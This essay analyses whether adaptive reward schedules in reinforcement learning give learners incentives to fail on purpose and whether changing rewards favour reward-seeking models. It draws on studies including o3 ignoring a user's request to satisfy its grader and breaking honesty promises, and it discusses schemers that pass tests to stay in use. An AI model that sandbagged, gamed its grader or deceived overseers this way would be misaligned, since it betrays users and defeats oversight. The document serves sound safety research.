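Huang and colleagues' one-way rule worked well, with an average success rate of 69.7% across three test environments. Timetables that faded the guidance out linearly over 20, 40, 60 and 80 updates gave 68.3%, 59.6%, 63.3% and 63.5%. The best timetable came close, but finding it required trying all four. Each figure comes from repeated tests of one trained model per environment, so it doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. The uneven pattern across the four timetables suggests that chance played some part.

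### When failing pays more than succeeding

Suppose each success earns 1, and the schedule adds a bonus of 0.8 to every attempt while the success rate is below 70%. A learner that always succeeds loses the bonus and earns 1 per attempt, while one that fails on purpose often enough to hold its success rate at 69% earns an average of 0.69 + 0.8 = 1.49.

With a constant bonus weight w, always succeeding earns 1 + 0.8w and succeeding 69% of the time earns 0.69 + 0.8w. Always succeeding earns 0.31 more, whatever the value of w. No fixed mixture of the two rewards makes deliberate failure worthwhile, so if a learner did fail for this reason, the schedule would be the cause.

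In general, a learner gains by holding back if the bonus is larger than the share of successes it has to give up. The bonus must exceed roughly 0.3 if the threshold is 70%, and 0.9 if it is 10%. Freitag and colleagues' schedule for phasing in penalties has a low threshold of this kind. A learner could postpone the penalties by staying below the threshold, but it would usually give up most of the task reward.

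The sudden removal matters too. A graded rule could shrink the bonus in proportion to success, so that it falls from 0.8 at no success to zero at 70%:

| Success rate | Constant full bonus | Bonus removed at 70% | Bonus shrinking to zero at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 35% | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| 69% | 1.49 | 1.49 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the graded rule, full success earns the most reward, and failing would earn more only if the starting bonus were larger than 1. A learner that moved in small steps could still get stuck, because its reward falls slightly as its success rate rises from 0% to 70%, but it would have no incentive to stop at 69%.

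Making the removal permanent does not help, because a learner that never reaches the threshold keeps the bonus forever.

### Why ordinary training does not teach it

An incentive affects a learner only if something in the training connects the behaviour to its reward. Here the reward for failing comes in later attempts. So either the training method must credit the learner's choices with their effects on those attempts, or the learner must understand how its training works and care about later reward.

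Ordinary episodic training does not credit a failure for keeping the bonus on in later attempts. In REINFORCE, the return that scales each update includes no reward from after the attempt ends. With the bonus, a success earns 1.8 and a failure 0.8; without it, they earn 1 and 0. Success earns 1 more in both cases, so training on average raises the success rate past the threshold. The same holds for GRPO and for a critic that predicts reward only up to the end of the attempt.

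The reward that this kind of training ignores can be large. Suppose the rule averages the last five batches of 128 attempts, and the learner's true success rate is exactly at the 70% threshold. One more failure lowers the chance of losing the bonus by about 3.4 percentage points in each of the next five updates. The bonus is worth about 102 per update across the batch. A failure that reduces reward by 1 therefore adds about 18 in later bonuses, but none of the 18 enters the update for the attempt that failed.

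Joining attempts into one continuous task would remove the boundary between them, but discounting would usually still make the later payoff from failing negligible. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its value. The risk is greater when a robot learns while it works, its discount factor is very close to 1, and its schedule reacts quickly.

### Incentives that a change of algorithm can reveal

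Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied whether short-sighted training reliably keeps the incentive to seek such payoffs hidden. They call an incentive present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would come to act on it with enough training and capacity, and hidden if the learner would not. A learner may still not pursue a revealed incentive, for instance because the behaviour is too hard to learn.

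In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next step's reward by 1. Always cooperating earns 0 per step, while always defecting earns −0.5. The designers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should defect. Deliberate failure under a schedule has the same structure, with a small loss now and a larger gain later.

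Agents trained with plain REINFORCE almost never learned to cooperate. They often did once Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that had been cooperating earned more reward as a result, so the program copied it, even though no individual update rewarded cooperation. Larger populations and more frequent copying made cooperation more common.

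A designer could reproduce the problem by tuning learners under an adaptive schedule. If the tuning program ranks them by total reward, a learner stuck at 69% success scores 1.49 and one that always succeeds scores 1.0. The program will then copy the learner that fails more often, even if that learner is simply worse at the task. Ranking learners by task reward alone removes the problem. Wang and colleagues' teacher is also an outer loop around the student's training, but its only reward is the student's task reward, so keeping the student weak would not increase it.

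Krueger and colleagues also found the problem without population-based training. They tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, again with a discount factor of zero but with no outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. When an agent that mostly repeats its moves cooperates, it has usually cooperated on the previous move too, so it credits the current move with the reward that the previous one earned.

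An adaptive schedule could mislead a learner in a similar way through its replay buffer. Suppose the bonus is 1.2 and the buffer stores rewards as they were originally given. Most failures come from early training, when the bonus was on, so they have a stored reward of 1.2. Most successes come from after the bonus was removed, so they have a stored reward of 1. A critic trained on this data could rate failing above succeeding, even though success earned 1 more than failure both before and after the removal. Relabelling the stored steps with the current reward prevents this.

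Krueger and colleagues propose rotating learners through several copies of the environment, so that when one learner gives up reward now for a later gain, a different learner receives the gain. This reduced cooperation to near-normal levels in most versions of the test, but it did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender. A designer could apply the same idea to a schedule by basing one group's reward on another group's success rate. The drawback is that a slow group could lose its shaping because a fast one had improved.

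### When the reward changes within an attempt

Ordinary training credits a choice with its effects later in the same attempt, and those effects can include a change in the reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines this possibility in agents that learn what their reward is while already pursuing it. This learning process is riggable if the agent's policy can change which reward the agent should expect to end up with.

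In one experiment, an agent on a small grid can collect money, worth 10 under a banker's reward, or a stethoscope, worth 1 under a doctor's. It loses 0.1 for each step. Asking a parent settles which reward applies, and until then the agent is scored on the average of the two. When both parents would answer "doctor", agents trained with Q-learning learned to go straight for the money without asking. They scored 4.9 under the averaged reward, but −0.1 under the doctor's reward.

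Deliberate failure also resembles a stranger behaviour that Armstrong and colleagues describe, in which an agent chooses a policy that is worse by every reward it might end up with. Always succeeding beats a 69% success rate by 1 to 0.69 on the task reward, and by 1.8 to 1.49 with the bonus. The 69% policy loses both comparisons and still earns more under the schedule. They prove that every riggable process either leads to such a sacrifice or would do so if its rewards had different labels. (Their theorem concerns a single reward that scores the whole history, whereas a schedule scores each attempt by the reward in force, so the match is close but not exact.)

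A Q-learning agent on a 12-square grid is a very simple learner, and it found this behaviour without any understanding of its training. Designers should therefore be more careful with schedules that change the reward during an attempt. If a schedule cuts a bonus once a robot has made enough progress, for example, ordinary training could teach the robot to stay just short of that point.

### Agents that look further ahead

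Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) state in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can have a reason to influence its reward function only if a causal chain leads from its actions, through that function, to rewards it is trying to maximise. An adaptive schedule contains such a chain, because failures lower the measured success rate, which changes the shaping weight. This makes an incentive to fail possible but doesn't prove that one exists. Under the graded rule above, for example, the chain exists but full success still earns the most reward.

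Much of the worry about reward tampering concerns agents that rewrite the code that scores them. An agent would need no special access to game a schedule, because every learner can fail. Gaming a schedule could still count as tampering under Everitt and colleagues' definition, since the designer assumes that the success rate measures ability, and deliberate failure makes that assumption false.

One of their solutions is for the agent to judge all future outcomes by the current reward, and to plan as if that reward would never change. While the bonus is on, such an agent values full success at 1.8 per attempt and a 69% success rate at 1.49, so it has no reason to fail. If the agent instead anticipates that a later reward will change its behaviour, it may try to keep the current reward. The robot arm that earns more by clutching its block than by placing it would then have a reason to prevent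 the switch to the task reward.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine how far ahead an agent must plan before it gains from influencing its reward function. They focus on AI systems that can change what their users want, but the mathematics applies to any reward function that the agent's actions can change. In one case, there are two reward functions and the change between them is one-way. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, an agent that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

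In their example, a recommender system can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist. The user rates the first step at −100 and every later one at +100, so the total becomes positive at the third step. A learner that has already lost its shaping reward would have to wait much longer for a net gain. Suppose the rule averages the last 640 attempts, the learner now always succeeds, and the shaping reward returns when the average drops below 70%. The learner would have to fail 193 times in a row to get the reward back, and would have a net gain after about 590 attempts. If the reward returned only below 50%, the learner would need 321 failures and about 980 attempts. Separate thresholds therefore make it harder to regain the shaping reward, but they don't affect a learner that avoids losing it in the first place.

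A shorter horizon rules out plans of this kind but not every kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets engagement immediately but loses the user's trust later. A system that maximizes only the next click will choose clickbait, which a system with a longer horizon would avoid. Under a reward schedule, a learner that maximizes only the current attempt's reward has no incentive to fail now to earn later bonuses, but it can still exploit a reward that changes within the attempt.

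Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what such a system should maximise. They find that each either leaves some incentive for undesirable influence or can make the system too cautious to be useful. The problem is hard largely because nobody can say which version of a person's preferences should count. A reward schedule is simpler in this respect because the designer has already chosen the task reward as the standard.

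### What experiments show, and how to test for it

None of these experiments shows an agent failing on purpose to keep a shaping reward. Krueger and colleagues' tests come closest, because their agents gave up immediate reward for later reward, even though their designers had set them to count only immediate reward. But those agents had only a single parameter or a handful of value estimates, and no shaping reward. There is some evidence that language models can influence their own training through what they choose to explore. That makes the premise of a learner that understands its training and cares about later reward more plausible for language models than for a simulated robot arm.

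A learner whose success rate settles just below the threshold may be holding back to keep the bonus, or it may still need the shaping. In the simple model of oscillation, success hovered around 70% only because the learner still needed the shaping. To tell the two apart, a designer could save a copy of the learner, remove the shaping permanently and continue training. The success rate should fall, at least for a while, if the learner depended on the shaping, but rise if it had been holding back, because failure no longer brings a bonus.

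The designer can also prevent the learner from influencing the schedule. One of Armstrong and colleagues' solutions is to use the reward that the process would have produced if the agent had followed some fixed policy. For a schedule, this could mean recording when earlier runs became ready for each switch and using the same times in a new run. Wu and colleagues similarly chose the switch on one set of runs and fixed it before testing on another. The new runs reached an average best score of 0.394, about the same as before.

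The drawback of a fixed schedule is that it cannot adjust if the new learner is slower. Huang and colleagues tried a linear fade that ended at the same updates at which their adaptive rule had withdrawn the teacher. Average success was 63.9%, compared with 69.7% under the adaptive rule. The two methods also reduced the guidance differently before that point, so the fixed timing may not explain the whole gap.

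## Whether changing rewards favour agents that pursue reward itself

An agent needs some information about how its reward works to fail on purpose and keep a bonus. Some language models have this information, unlike a simulated robot arm. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. A user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model explicitly disregarded the user's request to satisfy the grader.

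Reward-seeking means choosing actions by reasoning about what will earn reward, whatever that happens to be. Meinke (2026) distinguishes it from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. The boat that circled in the lagoon hacked its reward without any concept of reward. A coding model that considers faking its test results, then decides against it because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking but hasn't hacked its reward.

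Meinke worries that competent reward-seekers behave well under oversight and badly once they expect the grader to be absent or easy to fool. A good score on the task reward would therefore not reveal them. If changing the reward makes such agents more likely, a schedule could do harm that no one could predict by inspecting its rewards.

### From changing rewards to reward-seeking

The argument has four steps:

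1. Training strengthens whatever patterns of thought lead to reward.
2. A habit fitted to one reward earns less once the reward changes.
3. A disposition to work out what now earns reward loses little.
4. Each change therefore favours reward-seeking, and repeated changes add up.

There is some evidence that training strengthens behaviour in roughly the way the argument requires. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how common a behaviour will become in a language model from two measurements. One is the share π of attempts that already show the behaviour before reinforcement learning begins. The other is its advantage g, the number of standard deviations by which its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. If L is the log-odds of the behaviour, ln(π / (1 − π)), the rule is

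dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × π × (1 − π)

where κη is a constant for the speed of learning, which the Beam team fitted to a single run. These predictions were more accurate than predictions from the starting share alone. The equation has the same form as the earlier one for a learner with a slightly inferior habit, so here too a rare behaviour spreads slowly even if it earns much more.

Reward-seeking isn't the only disposition broad enough to survive a change of reward. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, points out that rewarding a behaviour highly makes it more skilful and also reinforces the motivation behind it, at the expense of other motivations. A change of reward may therefore change an agent's actions without changing its motive. For example, a coding model that tries to help its users could learn that they now want shorter answers and go on trying to help.

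Schedules that move from dense to sparse reward work against the helpful motive, though, because their early reward sometimes favours the wrong behaviour. While the bonus for holding the block is high, an arm trying to do what its designer wants would place the block anyway, but a reward-seeking arm would keep holding it and earn more reward. Training in that stage favours the reward-seeking arm, although a constant bonus of the same size would too.

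### An illustration with several switches

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a learner approaches each attempt either by habit or by seeking reward. Training lasts 400 units of time, and the reward changes at equal intervals. Under each reward, including the first, the learner earns nothing by habit for 10 units while it adjusts, and then earns 1 per unit. When it seeks reward, it identifies the right behaviour 95% of the time, so it earns an average of 0.95 per unit throughout.

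With N different rewards, reward-seeking is ahead by 0.95 for 10N units and behind by 0.05 for the rest. Its accumulated advantage is

0.95 × 10N − 0.05 × (400 − 10N) = 10N − 20

Putting this into the equation above, with κη set to 1 and g taken as the plain difference in reward, gives the following results:

| Number of rewards | Length of each stage | Final share of reward-seeking, starting from 1% | Final share of reward-seeking, starting from 10% |
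|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed reward) | 400 | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 200 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 3 | 133 | 1.2% | 80% |
| 4 | 100 | 1.6% | 95% |
| 8 | 50 | 89% | 99% |

The jump between four rewards and eight occurs because rare behaviours spread slowly. A learner that starts at 1% needs an accumulated advantage of about 54 to reach 50%. Four rewards provide only 20, while eight provide 60.

Most of the schedules described so far have two or three stages. With two, the gains and losses in this example cancel exactly, and with three, reward-seeking stays rare unless it was already fairly common. The argument is therefore weak for a robot arm, which starts with no representation of reward, and stronger for a language model that already reasons about graders in a tenth of its attempts.

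The objection also applies to gradual schedules, even though they have more steps. The outcome depends on how often the old habit stops earning reward, which can be far less often than the reward changes. Under linear annealing, the robot arm's reward changed slightly at every update, but its best behaviour changed only once. If a habit can adapt to a slowly changing reward and loses nothing after the first stage, reward-seeking ends at 0.8% in this example however many steps there are. A robot that has learned to walk, for instance, still collects most of its reward when a small energy penalty appears.

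The 95% accuracy is also a generous assumption. If reward-seeking identifies the right behaviour with probability q, its accumulated advantage over N rewards is 10N − 400(1 − q). At 80% accuracy, even eight rewards leave reward-seeking at 1%, and at lower accuracy it becomes rarer. Under many schedules the learner could hardly do better than guess, because nothing it observes indicates which reward is in force. The robot arm's observations are its joint angles and the position of the block, which look the same before and after the designer removes a bonus.

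A language model may have more information about the reward, such as test files, instructions or a description of the scoring. OpenAI notes that models also appear to become more aware of their situation as they become more capable. But if the prompts stay the same when the reward changes, even a capable reward-seeker will start the new stage by acting on the old reward, as a learner driven by habit would. Its remaining advantage is that it may need to correct only one belief about the grader, while the habit-driven learner has to correct many separate habits.

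### Motives that earn the same reward

The idea that patterns of thought compete in this way is called the behavioural selection model. It treats an AI's behaviour as the product of many such patterns, each gaining or losing influence according to the behaviour it causes. A pattern's success depends partly on how well that behaviour scores and partly on how readily training produces the pattern in the first place.

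Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a post by an AI safety group, uses the model to identify three families of motives that all score about as well as possible:

- **Fitness-seekers** aim at having influence over the AI's behaviour once it is in use, or at something that closely causes such influence. Reward is the best-known example.
- **Schemers** want something else and seek influence because it would help them get it.
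- **Kludges** are patchworks of narrower drives that together produce high-scoring behaviour.

All three score well, so the reward doesn't determine which of them training produces. Redwood Research argues that fitness-seekers and schemers have an advantage in simplicity, because a single goal that applies everywhere gets reinforced in more situations. But a schemer needs an extra reasoning step, such as "seek reward only while it serves my real goal". If training never requires that step, the schemer may lose it and become a fitness-seeker.

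The main objection to expecting reward-seekers is that a patchwork of habits can also earn high reward. Højmark and colleagues cite Alex Turner's 2022 argument that a model can consistently take highly rewarded actions without reasoning about the reward process or having a concept of reward. Reward changes the learner's habits, but the update rule doesn't require the learner to want reward. A schedule with three stages might then produce three habits in turn, each replacing the last. If some cue marks the stages, the learner could keep all three habits and use each when its cue appears.

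Turner's point refutes the claim that reward-seeking must develop, but it is weaker against the claim that frequent changes make it more likely. An agent that relies on a collection of habits learned under earlier rewards has none suited to an unfamiliar reward, so it loses some reward each time one is introduced. More frequent changes make these losses more frequent. With only three stages, the losses are small and brief.

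A fitness-seeker might also pursue something other than reward. Redwood Research, for example, distinguishes an AI that seeks reward over the whole attempt from one that seeks the return on each single action. The two behave alike when the only reward comes at the end. Training can favour the second kind if it scores different actions by slightly conflicting standards. Zhao and colleagues' video-editing experiment had such a conflict until they phased out the ratings of single turns. Nobody measured the model's motives, so the experiment shows only that a schedule can change which kind of fitness-seeker the reward favours.

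A third kind, the influence-seeker, will give up reward now if that helps it survive into the deployed system. Unlike an AI that cares only about the current attempt, it could have a reason to fail deliberately under an adaptive schedule if failing would help preserve it.

Trying to get rid of reward-seekers may also produce influence-seekers. Redwood Research suggests identifying reward-seekers with "honest tests", in which the developer truthfully offers an AI control over its own training in a sealed environment and records whether it sets its reward to the maximum. If the developer then trains against the behaviour the test reveals, the reward changes in response to what the AI does, much as in an adaptive schedule. Redwood Research warns that this may favour AIs that disbelieve the test, or influence-seekers and schemers that pass it to stay in use. Even a single change of this kind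 could therefore do harm by selecting for such AIs.

### A toy model of varied training

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 blog post, turns the selection argument into equations. Its toy model classifies every attempt at a task as reward-seeking or not, and follows how common reward-seeking becomes in each training environment. Three kinds of quantity determine the result:

- **The initial skill gap** is how much better the learner does at first when it reasons about reward than when it relies on local skill, meaning skill at the particular task.
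- **Learnability** is how quickly each approach improves with practice. The approach that the learner uses more often gets more practice.
- **Transfer** is how far learning in one environment carries over to others. Both the tendency to reason about reward and the skill at doing so can transfer, and so can local skill.

Both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score. In a single environment, reward-seeking can still become dominant, either because it scores higher at the start and local skill doesn't catch up in time, or because it starts with the same score and improves faster.

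The more environments there are, the more transfer matters. Suppose that practice at reasoning about reward helps a tenth as much in every other environment as in the one where it takes place, while practice at a local skill helps only a hundredth as much. If the learner practises equally in 41 environments, its reward-seeking skill improves 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5 times as fast in each environment as it would from practice there alone. Its local skills improve only 1.4 times as fast.

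The post predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Enough variety can make up for reward-seeking being rarer at the start. The boundary between training that leads to reward-seeking and training that doesn't is nearly a straight line when variety and the initial rarity of reward-seeking are both plotted on logarithmic scales. In simulations with environments of differing similarity, the prediction held as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage in skill on average and transferred no worse than local skills did.

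The simulations can't show whether real training meets those conditions. The model also assumes that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help a learner that reasons about reward, an assumption the post calls unrealistic, and it includes no penalty for the extra reasoning. A reader commented on the post that arithmetic probably also transfers well, though it isn't reward-seeking. Varied training may therefore favour many general abilities, including some the designer wants.

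The toy model trains on all environments at once. Its author also tried a curriculum of increasingly difficult environments "a little bit" and reports that the conclusions seemed to stay the same. That informal check varied the environments but not the reward. The difference could matter a great deal, because a robot that moves on to a harder maze can still use what it learned in the easier one, whereas a robot whose reward changes may no longer earn any reward with its old skill. In the toy model's terms, the change would reopen the skill gap. This would favour reward-seeking if the learner could tell what the new reward was, and the post assumes a reward that the learner can infer.

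The post also assumes that training runs until nothing more changes, but a designer usually has a fixed budget. Splitting that budget evenly among 41 environments gives each 1/41 of the practice. In the example above, reward-seeking skill would then get about 12% as much effective practice in each environment as it would if the whole budget went there, and local skill would get about 3%. Both skills would therefore improve more slowly, especially local skill.

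A reward schedule also divides a fixed budget among its rewards, but it adds variety only to the extent that those rewards call for different behaviour. The post's prediction doesn't imply that training on the rewards in sequence has a different effect from training on them all at once.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to quantify arguments of this kind. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several training set-ups. They think such measurements give researchers a shared basis for testing claims in a debate that is still mostly qualitative.

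### What the measurements show

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that pursues its grader's approval and a model that pursues the task itself behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, got around this by training two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that the copies' behaviour differs in the direction of what each learned the grader rewards.

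They used documents instead of prompt instructions because a capable model may recognise a stated preference as a test. In one of their examples, a model wrote that it would side with users because graders would reward that.

In one test, the model had to either keep an explicit promise to be honest or break it to finish a coding task. Each percentage below is based on about 300 attempts.

| Saved copy of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
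|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

As a side effect, both sets of documents lowered the early copy's rate of broken promises well below its original level, probably because they drew attention to honesty. Comparing the two sets allows for this, since both mention honesty.

The pattern also appeared in harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided more with the grader as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This suggests that the models had become more responsive to graders in particular, not just to anything they read. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b,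 an open-weight OpenAI model, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results support the first step of the argument, because reward-seeking grew during ordinary training of a capable model. They don't test the later steps. The late copy of o3 had more training of every kind than the early one, so the comparison can't isolate an effect of changing the reward.

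The growth isn't universal either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for this to overturn the original result, but it counts against Meinke's broader statement that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. It also means that researchers have to examine each model's training separately.

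If a schedule did produce a reward-seeker, ending on the right reward might not remove it. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker that correctly predicts its grader gets full reward, so training has nothing to penalise. They also suggest that training against its mistakes may only change its beliefs about what earns reward in a particular setting. Reward-seeking would then be unusually persistent among the leftover habits described earlier, because each new stage of the schedule would teach the agent about the next grader without weakening its motive.

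### The experiment that is missing

Nobody appears to have compared reward-seeking under a reward schedule with reward-seeking under a fixed reward, though the tools to do so now exist. An experimenter could take a small language model and a set of writing or coding tasks, and prepare eight rewards that each favour a different feature of the answer, such as brevity or a particular style. Every prompt would include a short description of the current grader, except in one condition without the description.

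All the models would start from the same saved copy, receive the same number of updates, and finish with the same period on the task reward. One group would have only the task reward throughout, and others would have each of the remaining rewards for the whole period before that finish. The most informative comparisons are with these groups:

| Training before the final period | Expected reward-seeking if the changes themselves matter | Expected reward-seeking if only variety matters |
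|---|---|---|
| Eight rewards in sequence, with descriptions | High | High |
| The same eight rewards in random order from one attempt to the next, with descriptions | Lower | Equally high |
| Eight rewards in sequence, without descriptions | Close to the fixed-reward groups | Close to the fixed-reward groups |

If the sequence and the random mixture produced equal amounts of reward-seeking, the reward-seeking would count as an inherited failure, because a designer could get it without changing the mixture. Training another group on two rewards would test whether ordinary schedules have enough variety to affect reward-seeking, and training a group with slow blending would test whether habits can adapt as fast as the reward changes.

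To make such an experiment practical, *Physics of RL* proposes first training the model by imitation to reason about reward more often. A modest amount of reinforcement learning would then be enough to show whether this tendency grows or shrinks. All groups need the same preparation, and the conclusions would apply most directly to models that already have the tendency.

A model that learns to follow the descriptions of the grader may just be good at following instructions. The final measurement should therefore use Højmark and colleagues' invented documents, on unfamiliar tasks where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. It also needs repeated training runs. If the measured gap had a standard deviation of 10 points across runs, an experimenter would need about 16 runs per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points.

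Developers who have checkpoints from past training could first run a smaller test. They could apply the same measurement just before and just after a change of reward, and again at the start and end of an equally long stretch in which the reward stayed the same. If reward-seeking grew no faster across the change than across the unchanged stretch, a large experiment would be harder to justify.
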